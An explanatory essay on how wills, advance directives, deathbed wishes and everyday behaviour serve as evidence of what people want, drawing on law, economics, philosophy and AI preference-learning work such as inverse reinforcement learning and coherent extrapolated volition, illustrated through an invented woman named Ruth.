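# Deathbed wishes, wills and advance directives as evidence of what people want, and how AI should use them

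## Final statements and everyday choices: the question and its terms

A final statement is any expression of wishes or values that a person makes near the end of life or in preparation for it. Most take one of four forms: a deathbed wish, a will, an advance directive (a document about medical treatment for a time when its writer can no longer decide) or a legacy letter. Doctors, relatives, executors and courts rely on these statements once the person has died or lost the ability to decide. The statements often conflict with how the person lived. For example, a man who saw little of his brother may ask for him at the end, or a woman with no record of giving may leave money to charity. Anyone acting for such a person needs to know whether the statement or the habit is the better guide, and whether either obliges them to act.

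Economists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers have each studied parts of this problem. More recently, researchers have proposed programs that predict which treatment an unconscious patient would choose. People also give AI agents, which act on their behalf, continuing access to their correspondence and money, and that access can outlast their ability to give instructions.

### The case of Ruth

Ruth is an invented example. She ran a bookkeeping business for forty years, worked every weekend and gave nothing to charity. Ten years before she died, she signed an advance directive refusing mechanical ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. Three years before she died, she made a will leaving a third of her estate to a hospice and the rest to her only son. On the Monday of her last week, in hospital with pneumonia, she asked her son to keep the house. By Thursday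 the infection had made her too delirious to follow what the doctors told her, and they had to decide whether to put her on a ventilator. She died on Sunday.

The house makes up most of the estate, so if Ruth's son keeps it, the hospice's third has to come from somewhere else, perhaps a loan against the property. The AI assistant Ruth used to run her affairs still holds her messages, accounts and calendar, but she never told it what to do if she fell ill or died.

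### Four kinds of final statement

A deathbed wish is something a dying person asks for or declares in their last days or hours, usually aloud to whoever is in the room. It needs no set form and no witness. The person can take it back for as long as they can speak, and afterwards it survives mainly in the memory of those who heard it. It ordinarily has no legal effect on property. Under section 9 of the *Wills Act 1837*, which governs wills in England and Wales, a will must be in writing, the testator (the person making it) must normally sign it, and two witnesses must be present together when the testator signs or acknowledges the signature. In *Formal requirements for a will*, the law firm Prettys mentions looser rules for soldiers on active service and sailors at sea. Ruth was neither, so what she said on Monday did not change her will.

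A will disposes of property at death. Its maker must usually be an adult of sound mind, as in the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code*. Testators can rewrite their wills as often as they like while they have the capacity to do so. Under *Revocation by Writing or by Act*, section 2-507 of the Uniform Probate Code (a model statute for US states), a later will revokes an earlier one that it contradicts. Burning or tearing a will with the intention of revoking it has the same effect. Under section 2-502, a notary can take the place of the witnesses, and a will in the testator's own handwriting can also count. Section 2-503 allows a court to accept a document that lacks the proper form if clear and convincing evidence shows that the dead person intended it as a will. English law may change, since the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) contains a draft Bill for a new Wills Act.

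An advance directive takes effect while its maker is still alive. A person with capacity writes it for a time when they no longer have capacity, to name a decision-maker, set out treatment wishes, or both. Those wishes can be for or against treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* includes one sample instruction not to prolong life in a persistent vegetative state and another, from a self-described fighter, never to stop life-sustaining treatment. The legal formalities depend on the place and the stakes. In England and Wales, an adult can refuse most treatments in advance without any special form, but under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. Ruth's refusal of ventilation would have to meet those requirements.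 The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, a US model act that applies only where a state adopts it, is less strict, and a spoken instruction can be enough.

Directives are also easier to undo than wills. The English statute lets people withdraw an advance refusal orally while they have capacity. It also invalidates a refusal if the person has since done anything "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining their fixed decision. If Ruth had agreed two years ago to spend time on a ventilator after surgery, her doctors would have reason to ask whether the old refusal still stood. The US model act lets people revoke a directive through any act that clearly shows they intend to, unless a court or an examining professional has found that they lack the capacity to revoke.

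A legacy letter, sometimes called an ethical will, is a letter to family or friends about values, memories, hopes or the reasons behind other decisions. Anyone can write one at any age and rewrite it at any time. It has no set form and usually no legal force. Ruth didn't write one, so her son can only guess why she chose the hospice.

Ruth made her two formal statements in good health, years before she died, and her informal one in the last week of her life. Whether a recent wish deserves more trust than an old document is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ for each kind of statement.

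### Preferences, capacity and surrogates

| Term | Meaning | Example from Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | What observers take a person to want on the evidence of their choices | Forty years of weekend work and no donations suggest that she put work or income ahead of leisure and giving |
| Stated preference | What a person says they want | She asks her son to keep the house |
| Considered preference | What a person wants, or would want, after informed and calm reflection | What she would say about ventilation if a doctor explained that she might need it for only three days |
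| Capacity | The ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision | On Monday she can discuss the house; on Thursday she cannot follow an explanation of ventilation |
| Surrogate | A person who decides for a patient without capacity | Her son, if the doctors turn to him on Thursday |
| Substituted judgment | The standard that tells a surrogate to decide as the patient would have decided | Her son declines the ventilator because she would have, although he would accept one himself |
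| Best interests | The standard that tells a surrogate to choose what is best for the patient, used when the patient's wishes are unknown | With no directive and no remembered conversation, he weighs her chance of recovery against the discomfort |

Revealed and stated preferences sometimes overlap. Signing a will is a choice as well as a statement, and so is paying a lawyer to draw one up. Considered preferences are harder to determine than either because they are partly hypothetical. Nobody can look up what Ruth would have wanted after a conversation that never took place. The concept exists because people's ordinary desires can be flawed in familiar ways. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, includes ignorance, irrational thinking and strong but passing emotion among these flaws, and adds that reflection makes a right answer more likely but does not guarantee one. A final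 statement may express a considered preference, but making it near death or in front of witnesses does not establish that it does.

Capacity is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to decide if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Everyone is presumed to have capacity, and an unwise choice alone is not enough to show otherwise. The Uniform Law Commission's commentary on its model act gives examples of how capacity can vary. A patient may be unable to compare treatments but still know that she wants her child to speak for her. Capacity can also return. If a patient is delirious because of an acute infection and the infection subsides, the earlier finding of incapacity no longer applies. If Ruth's pneumonia had responded to antibiotics on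 Friday, her doctors would have had to ask her again.

For patients who once had capacity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orthodox order of priority that is especially prevalent in law. A surrogate follows the advance directive if there is one, otherwise uses substituted judgment based on the patient's past decisions and values, and turns to best interests only when there is too little information to do that. The US model act follows much the same order, but English law does not. According to the official commentary on section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, best interests is an objective test, expressly not substituted judgment, and it applies to every decision that others make for a person without capacity. Past wishes still count as one factor among several, and a written statement is likely to carry particular weight if the person thought it through. A valid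 advance refusal of treatment is not weighed against other factors. The same sentence from Ruth could therefore settle the matter if she made it as a refusal in proper form, or be one factor among several if she said it to her son as a remark.

Surrogates seem to experience the two standards very differently. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (Braun, Naik and McCullough, 2009) drew on interviews with people who had decided for seriously ill relatives. Those who were sure of the patient's wishes did not feel they were deciding anything. For example, Mr H, who had a progressive nerve disease, had said for years that he never wanted to be on a ventilator, and when he became delirious his wife passed this on. Mrs F's husband, however, had never discussed medical care with her. After she had been on a ventilator for ten days, he had to choose between continuing and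 stopping, and he asked for everything to be done. Braun and colleagues propose calling what Mr H's wife did a report, and keeping the word "decision" for cases like Mrs F's.

### Evidence, authority and interest

A report of what someone wanted leaves open what others must do about it. Discussions of final statements often run together three questions that have separate answers:

- **Evidence:** what did the person want?
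- **Authority:** does that bind anyone?
- **Interest:** can acting on it still benefit the person?

Anything that helps show what a person wants can serve as evidence, whatever its legal form. Ruth's son could learn something about her wishes from a draft will she never signed, or from forty years of bank statements. Legal systems then set a standard that the evidence must meet before anyone may act on it. The case of Nancy Cruzan depended on such a standard. *Life and Death Choices after Cruzan* recounts that she had told close friends she would not want to live as a "vegetable". Missouri's highest court held that her family could not choose to end treatment without "clear and convincing" evidence of her wishes, and in 1990 the US Supreme Court upheld the use of that standard. Her wishes had not changed, but Missouri courts later found that the evidence of them did meet the standard, and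 she died some ten days after doctors withdrew artificial nutrition and hydration.

A statement's authority is distinct from its strength as evidence. The legal philosopher Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, illustrates this with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. An accident leaves him deranged and in need of a transfusion, and he demands the blood. If the document matters only as "rebuttable evidence of contemporary preference or choice", his demand rebuts it, and giving him the blood does not violate his autonomy. But if the document was an exercise of his right to run his own life, and only another exercise of that right can cancel it, the refusal stands, because a demand he makes while deranged does not qualify. Dworkin takes the latter view, and calls the authority of such earlier choices precedent autonomy. *Autonomy and the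 Moral Authority of Advance Directives* defends the opposite position, that respect for autonomy extends only to desires the person still has. People on either side can agree entirely about what the man wanted when he signed.

People with capacity may make choices that are against their interests, and others must often respect those choices anyway. Dworkin therefore separates a right to autonomy from a right to beneficence, meaning a right that others decide in one's best interests. Hawkins likewise warns against inferring that a choice is good for someone from the fact that others ought to honour it. It is stranger to speak of a person's interests after death, because the person will never know what happened. Dworkin holds that some interests survive death. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, it makes sense to preserve a dead sailor's beloved boat for his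 sake. *Advance Directives*, an article on people living with dementia, instead proposes replacing the conflict between autonomy and beneficence with the single principle of determining what is authentic to the person.

In Ruth's case, the answers to these questions differ. Her request about the house is fairly good evidence of what she wanted on Monday, because she was lucid and her son heard it himself. But it does not change the will, and if it binds him at all, it does so only morally. Whether keeping the house could do her any good after Sunday depends on whether the dead have interests. The gift to the hospice is weaker evidence of what she wanted, since she never gave to charity. But if the will is valid, her executors must carry it out, and they do not need to settle whether she really cared about hospices.

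On Thursday she was still alive, so the ventilator could have helped or harmed her in the ordinary sense. Her refusal might have bound the doctors even if she would have survived with a few days of ventilation. But evidence about what she had foreseen might also have stopped it from applying. Under the English statute, an advance refusal does not apply where there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person did not anticipate circumstances that would have changed their decision. A short, treatable infection could be such a circumstance. Her weekends at work may reveal a great deal about what she valued, but they are evidence without authority, since nobody has a duty to continue them.

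The questions are distinct, but the law sometimes makes one depend on another. Suppose Ruth had survived without capacity, with her son managing her money under a lasting power of attorney, the English document that appoints someone to act in such a case. Section 12 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* would let him make reasonable gifts from her money to a charity only if she had given to it or "might have been expected" to. Her bank records suggest she would not have given to the hospice, but her will suggests she would, so his power to make the gift would depend on which he, or a court, considered the better guide to what she wanted. Her AI assistant might have helpful evidence, such as a message to a friend explaining the bequest. That message would strengthen the case for the gift, but it would not by itself entitle the assistant to send the money.

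## Everyday behaviour as evidence of what a person wants

Ruth's bank statements show no gift to charity in forty years. Many economists would trust that record over her will, because it shows what she chose to do with her own money. Critics have objected that the formal theory behind this idea leaves out people's motives and their mistakes.

### Revealed preference

Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that people got from them. Nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that did without it. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes his theory as reversing the classical one, in which people's choices follow from their preferences. Samuelson started with the choices and treated a preference as only a formal way of representing them. The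 paper quotes the economist Ian Little, who thought this approach more scientifically respectable because it could explain consistent behaviour "without reference to anything other than behavior".

The theory starts from the rule that a person who takes one option when she could have had another reveals a preference for the first. To be consistent, she must not later take the second when the first is still available. Suppose wine costs £10 a bottle, paperbacks cost £5, and Ruth has £50. She buys four bottles and two books. Two bottles and four books would have cost £40, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. A month later the prices have swapped, and she spends £50 on two bottles and four books, although the first basket would have cost £40. No ranking that puts one basket above the other fits both purchases.

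If a person's choices pass this kind of test throughout, an economist can rank the options, give higher numbers to the higher-ranked ones and predict something about what she will buy when prices change. But the ranking covers only the kinds of options she has chosen between. Ruth chose between work and leisure thousands of times but never had to decide about a ventilator until her last week, and her purchases contain almost no information about whether she would want one.

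The ranking also leaves out Ruth's reasons. The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that the theory makes everyone selfish by definition. It counts whatever a person chooses as what she prefers, and defines her utility as a number representing that preference. An egoist and a "raving altruist" therefore both maximise their own utility, as long as their choices are consistent. Ruth may have worked weekends because she enjoyed it, because she wanted to leave money to her son, or because she felt she owed it to her clients. Her diary would look the same in all three cases, but someone deciding on her behalf would want to know which it was.

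Sen had made the general case in an earlier paper, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He summarises it as showing that the approach presumes "both too little and too much": too little because choices are not the only source of information about what people want, and too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare may be only one. Later in *Rational Fools* he calls acting on a principle, even though it lowers one's own welfare, commitment. He distinguishes it from sympathy, in which other people's suffering makes one feel worse. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he doubts that one preference ordering can represent all of a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices, and he writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit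 of a fool".

Even consistency is hard to judge from choices alone. People like variety, so choosing fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday is not a contradiction, and when months separate two choices, it is hard to tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In one of his examples, a guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. By the rule above, she has contradicted herself, because she chose no apple over an apple and then an apple over none. But anyone who knows that she thinks it rude to take the last apple will see no contradiction.

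### Why people choose what they would not endorse

These objections would hold even if nobody ever made a mistake. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) covers cases where people do make mistakes. It contrasts revealed preferences with normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and lists five conditions that make a gap between the two more likely. Its evidence comes mostly from American retirement saving.

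The first condition is passive choice, where people accept whatever happens if they do nothing. Four companies changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after starting work. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Their wishes about retirement are unlikely to have differed by that much. The second condition is complexity. For every ten extra investment funds on a plan's menu, participation is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. The third is lack of experience. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and few of them can have wanted to pay for being late. Cardholders learn from their fees, but workers get little feedback on whether they are saving enough for retirement. The fourth is marketing. Funds that track the same index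 of US shares charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten, and investors pay the higher fees partly because of branding.

The last condition is choice over time. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort on the day and brings 6 units of benefit afterwards, and a person counts everything in the future at half its value. A month ahead, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = +1 to her and she plans to do it. On the day, the effort counts in full and the total is −4 + 3 = −1, so she puts it off. Her plan and her behaviour reveal opposite preferences, and Beshears and colleagues point out that an economist needs a further assumption to decide which preference should count.

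Some of these conditions fit Ruth's record of giving. Not giving was the default every year, and she may have meant to give and never got round to it. If so, forty years without a donation is weaker evidence of what she wanted than it looks. Her will is closer to what Beshears and colleagues call an active decision, where a person has to state a choice. One firm required new employees to say within 30 days whether they wanted to join its savings plan. About 95% answered, and enrolment was between the rates for opt-in and automatic enrolment. But Ruth had no experience of ventilation when she wrote her advance directive, so lack of experience is a problem for final statements too.

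Economists have traditionally dismissed what people say about themselves. Beshears and colleagues give it some weight, though they would not take it at face value. They cite a US survey in which 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to. Cigarette sales alone would not show this. An interviewer can also ask people about a choice at any time, such as four hours before a restaurant meal, whereas the meal itself shows only what they chose at the table. Beshears and colleagues advise governments to steer people only when several measures of what those people want agree, and otherwise to leave them alone. Ruth's doctors could not leave her alone in this sense, because withholding the ventilator would have been as much a decision as using it.

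### Goals and errors that fit the same acts

Observers who allow for mistakes must use the same behaviour to work out both what a person wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it. Here are two accounts of why Ruth never gave up her weekend work. In both, she would first have to tell her clients, which would be unpleasant.

| | Ruth is content to work weekends | Ruth wants free weekends but puts it off |
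|---|---|---|
| Benefit of free weekends, once arranged | 2 | 6 |
| Cost of telling the clients | 4 | 4 |
| Weight she gives to anything in the future | 1 | ½ |
| Value of telling them today | 2 − 4 = −2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| What she does | Keeps working | Keeps working |

The first Ruth makes no error, while the second makes the same one every week for forty years. Their diaries are identical, but a relative who wanted to do right by each woman would treat them very differently.

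More observation can sometimes help. Suppose a friend offers Ruth a binding agreement to stop working weekends a month from now. The first Ruth refuses, since she still values the change at −2. The second accepts, because from a month away she values it at 3 − 2 = +1. But if Ruth accepts, her behaviour also fits a third account, in which she likes working weekends and agrees to whatever a persuasive friend proposes.

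Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can go on indefinitely. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program observes a person's behaviour and infers a reward function, meaning a score for outcomes that the person seems to be trying to maximise. Programmers use these methods when they cannot write down the right goal. To infer goals from behaviour, the program needs an assumption about how people act on their goals. A common one is that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually pick the better option and their slips are random. Given the roughly two thousand weekends Ruth worked, a program that assumes this would conclude that she preferred work, since random slips would not all favour work. If she was procrastinating, observing more weekends would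 make the program more confident in the wrong answer.

The proof assumes an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean whatever turns the person's goals into actions, including all her biases. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because some possible planner would produce that behaviour regardless of the goal. Even this observer therefore cannot rule out any goal without making assumptions about the planner.

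Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation, and find that preferring the simplest does not help. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by fixed routine. In another, she values each thing she does because she does it, and so never errs. In a third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which she has the reverse goal but plans against it, and so behaves the same way.

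Exactly opposite goals can each plausibly explain the same action. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better.

An observer breaks the tie by making an assumption about the person's goals or errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. In Ruth's case, one such assumption is that a choice made calmly and in advance is closer to a person's goals than one made on the day. Under that assumption, her signing the friend's agreement counts in favour of the second account. People often agree when they judge each other's aims, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that they share assumptions of this kind. Behaviour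 can therefore still be evidence of what a person wants, but only in combination with such assumptions.

The same holds for words. If Ruth had said in her last week that she wished she had taken her weekends off, that would also have been behaviour, and someone could explain it as tiredness or kindness to her son. It would support the second account only if we assume that sincere statements made in those conditions reflect what a person wants. Theories of considered preference try to specify when that assumption is justified.

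### Evidence from recommender systems

Companies that choose what people see online infer preferences from behaviour on a very large scale. Their ranking programs predict which posts or videos a user will click on, reply to or linger over, and show more of those. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away. The paper asks whether a platform run solely for its users' welfare could still go wrong.

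In their model the user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences are the ones that count. She views items one at a time. Each is worth *v* to her on average, and her time elsewhere is worth *W* per item. After each item there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the item triggers an impulse to view the next one whether she wants it or not. A visit therefore has two phases. In the first she is enjoying herself, and in the second she has had enough but impulse keeps her there. The expected number of items and the expected net benefit are:

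- Items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second figure would be negative, she stays away altogether. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, making the content more compulsive has these effects:

| Probability of an impulse (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
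| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

Her longest visits do her no good, and just beyond that point she quits. But visits of ten items can also benefit her. If *p* is 0 and *q* rises to 0.9 because the content holds her interest for longer, she again views ten items on average and gains 10. A platform that measures only visit length cannot tell these cases apart. For some kinds of content, enjoyment and time spent rise together, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not conclude that engagement is always misleading.

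Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for such a gap among 806 users of Twitter (now X), recruited in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

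Across all tweets, participants rated the engagement-based selection very slightly higher (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they rated it lower (by 0.18). The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological one. At least for politics, then, what held people's attention differed modestly from what they said they wanted.

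Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what the person had said they wanted. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, so Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate and not just a reflex. The pool of tweets was small, and engagement had selected about half of it, so participants may have had few civil tweets from opponents to choose. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that people's statements express their better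 selves and their clicks only their impulses.

### The case for trusting what people do

The oldest argument for treating behaviour as evidence is that people have to give something up when they act. Ruth gave up her free time every Saturday she worked. She gave up nothing by asking her son to keep the house, and the hospice will receive money she could no longer have spent. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. They may have been procrastinating, or they may have given the answer they thought a responsible person should give. Sacrifice doesn't guarantee sincerity, since people also make sacrifices to impress others, but it does filter out wishes that people hold only while they have to give up nothing for them.

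A habit also reflects a longer period than a deathbed wish. It has lasted through many moods and chances to change, while the wish comes from one day, possibly one of pain or fear. Beshears and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the choices of experienced people for a similar reason. When a cardholder pays a fee, the likelihood that she pays the same fee the next month falls by a third, so her later behaviour is a better guide to what she wants. This argument is strongest where people soon see the harm from their mistakes. It is weaker for weekend work, where the harm may not become clear until it is too late to correct the mistake.

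Another defence is philosophical and concerns values more than tastes. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, though he sincerely believes this is wrong because it deprives Jim's owner of her property. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim. He later blames weakness and a bad upbringing. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck acts for a good reason and deserves credit for it. On her reading, he has spent a long time with Jim and has come to see him as a fellow human being, although he never puts this into words, and this perception stops him from turning Jim in. She takes his stated belief to be only what his society taught him. If Arpaly is right, people can be mistaken about their own values, and their conduct can be better evidence of those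 values than what they say.

Readers side with Huck's conduct, however, partly because they already know that slavery is wrong. They would probably side with the belief over the conduct of an employer who sincerely believes in equal treatment but keeps rejecting black applicants. Whether to trust conduct or belief then depends on the observer's moral judgement, whereas a surrogate has to work out what the patient would have decided, which may not be the most admirable choice. Arpaly's argument still gives Ruth's son a reason to look beyond the bank statements. Suppose he finds that for years his mother did a bankrupt neighbour's accounts on Sundays and never sent a bill, while telling everyone that she worked only for the money. That unpaid work would be better evidence of what she cared about than her description of herself, and it would make the gift to the hospice much less surprising.

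## Considered preferences and the case for trusting final statements

Ruth's diary fits several accounts of what she wanted, and so would anything she said about her work in her last week. To choose between those accounts, we need some idea of what it means to want something on reflection. Philosophers and economists have proposed several definitions, and most of them are based on what Ruth would want if she were better informed or calmer.

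### What counts as a considered preference

People can get what they want and be no better off. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. He also imagines someone who would love pineapple but does not want it because they have never tasted it. In both cases, what the person would want with better information is a better guide to what would benefit them.

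The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true preferences. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including any based on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi still thought that only her own preferences could settle what was good for her. In his view, calling a want bad for her means that it conflicts with something she wants more deeply. Suppose Ruth refused ventilation because she believed that nobody comes off a ventilator. Her true preference would depend on what she would choose if she knew that some patients need one for only a few days.

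The philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Any desire that survives counts as rational. Suppose Ruth worked weekends because her father had told her that idle people end up poor. She could go through her savings every Friday evening, confirm that she had enough for thirty years, and see after a few months whether the urge to work had faded. Brandt called this reflection value-free. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter by the philosopher Adrian Piper, disputes the label because the procedure ranks analysis and self-scrutiny above intuition and spontaneity. Piper does not think this ruins the account, since rational discussion needs some such commitment. But when applied to deathbed wishes, Brandt's test favours people who deliberate over people who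 speak spontaneously.

Asking what an informed person would want for herself can also give the wrong answer. A man who wants to see a film has reason to check when it starts, but a fully informed version of him already knows and has no wish to check. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Peter Railton's 1986 solution. Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with faultless reasoning about how to reach his ends. He calls this idealized person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. The informed filmgoer would want the actual one to check the times. An informed Ruth would need no explanation of ventilation herself, but she would want the actual Ruth to hear one before signing anything. Theories of this kind are called ideal adviser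 theories.

Harry Frankfurt's account does not depend on extra information. People have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him, and Frankfurt held that his will is not free when he takes it. A willing addict takes the same drug and is glad to want it. If Ruth spent every Friday wishing she did not feel driven to work, her diary would show only the desire she disowned. Nobody can interview A+, but a living person can report a second-order desire, so a final statement can be fairly direct evidence of one. But a second-order desire is still a desire, and Ruth might have picked hers up from a magazine article about balanced living and never examined it. A third-order desire would be open to the same doubt.

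The accounts suit different failures. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives but is inclined to buy a grand piano. He would donate if he pictured those lives vividly. He already knows the facts, so Brandt's procedure suits him better than more information would. Ernesto is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his hand, but he can't bring himself to do it. If he could step back and reflect dispassionately, he would want himself to do it. His case is closer to the conflict that Frankfurt described.

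### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a proposed goal for very powerful AI, given that people may ask for things they would regret. LessWrong, an online forum that discusses his work, illustrates extrapolation with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. If Fred asks for box A but you know the diamond is in box B, you can work out that he would want box B if he knew what you know.

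Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version of the proposal. The AI would do what existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, considered all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. It would act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agreed. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else. Yudkowsky meant this only for an extremely advanced AI whose builders were extremely confident that they could align it with such a complicated target.

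With only one person, the AI needs to extrapolate her preferences but doesn't need to find agreement with the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky explained how this works in a comment on the blog post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. The AI first builds a model that predicts the person's decisions. It then separates her values from her beliefs, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. Suppose she is about to drink a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. The original model predicts that she will drink it. With the false belief corrected, the model predicts that she will ask for water.

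The difficult step is separating values from beliefs and errors. Yudkowsky expected an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and separating the values from the rest of the model takes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. The assumption is easy to make about bleach, since almost nobody wants to drink it. It is harder to make about Ruth's weekends, because an AI would have to decide whether her dread of telling her clients was an obstacle to what she wanted or part of it.

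### Whether the idealised self is still the same person

Railton's adviser has to understand every life a person might lead. In 1994 Sobel argued that no one could do this from a single viewpoint. Some experiences have to be lived to be understood, and having one can make another impossible. An adviser comparing all of Ruth's possible first kisses couldn't experience the second one as a first kiss. The adviser might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is very different from having lived it, so the adviser might go mad or still misjudge the lives.

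crazy88, who co-wrote the blog post on ideal advisers, sets out two further objections from the same paper. A person's outlook changes, so Ruth has an informed adviser at fifty and another at seventy, and they may disagree. And an adviser accustomed to near-perfection may judge an ordinary life so limited that its owner would be better off dead, much as someone might judge life after a severe brain injury by comparison with life before it.

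Connie Rosati's objections, published in 1995, concern the adviser's character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that an adviser may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks. To understand how much a blunt woman hurts her friends, her adviser must feel for those friends. But the woman may feel nothing for them, and then it is unclear why the adviser's wishes should matter to her. Rosati also doubted that one personality could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity, because each life would change the person who has to judge it. An adviser who could enter fully into both would be too changeable to prefer either.

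Some replies lower the standard the adviser must meet. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. They would not apply to an account limited to what the person is capable of knowing, and Rosati herself wrote favourably of judgements made with available information and without emotional distress. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's worry about character by counting a person's ideals among that person's motivations. If Ruth wished she were more generous, an adviser who started from that wish would not be imposing an alien standard on her. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the pseudonymous writer gwern, objects that Sobel requires an adviser who never errs, a standard that no moral theory could meet.

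Another reply replaces the single adviser with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate several versions of Ruth, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No version would have to live every life, and the fifty-year-old and the seventy-year-old could bargain over their disagreements. crazy88 and the co-author think this answers three of Sobel's four objections, because an AI needs only a reasonably accurate estimate of what is good for Ruth, whereas Railton was trying to define it. One commenter asked why a vote should settle conflicts within one person when few people think it settles whose welfare matters more between different people. That is a fair question, and the result would also depend on which versions of Ruth were included.

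Yudkowsky answered the worry about death with a finding from psychology. People feel losses roughly twice as strongly as equal gains, so an adviser that compared Ruth's life with its own would see a terrible loss. An adviser that judged outcomes directly, knowing accurately how Ruth would experience them, would not make that mistake. He also denied that an adviser must adopt the desires of every life it considers. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he does not want that to count as a reason to give him heroin now.

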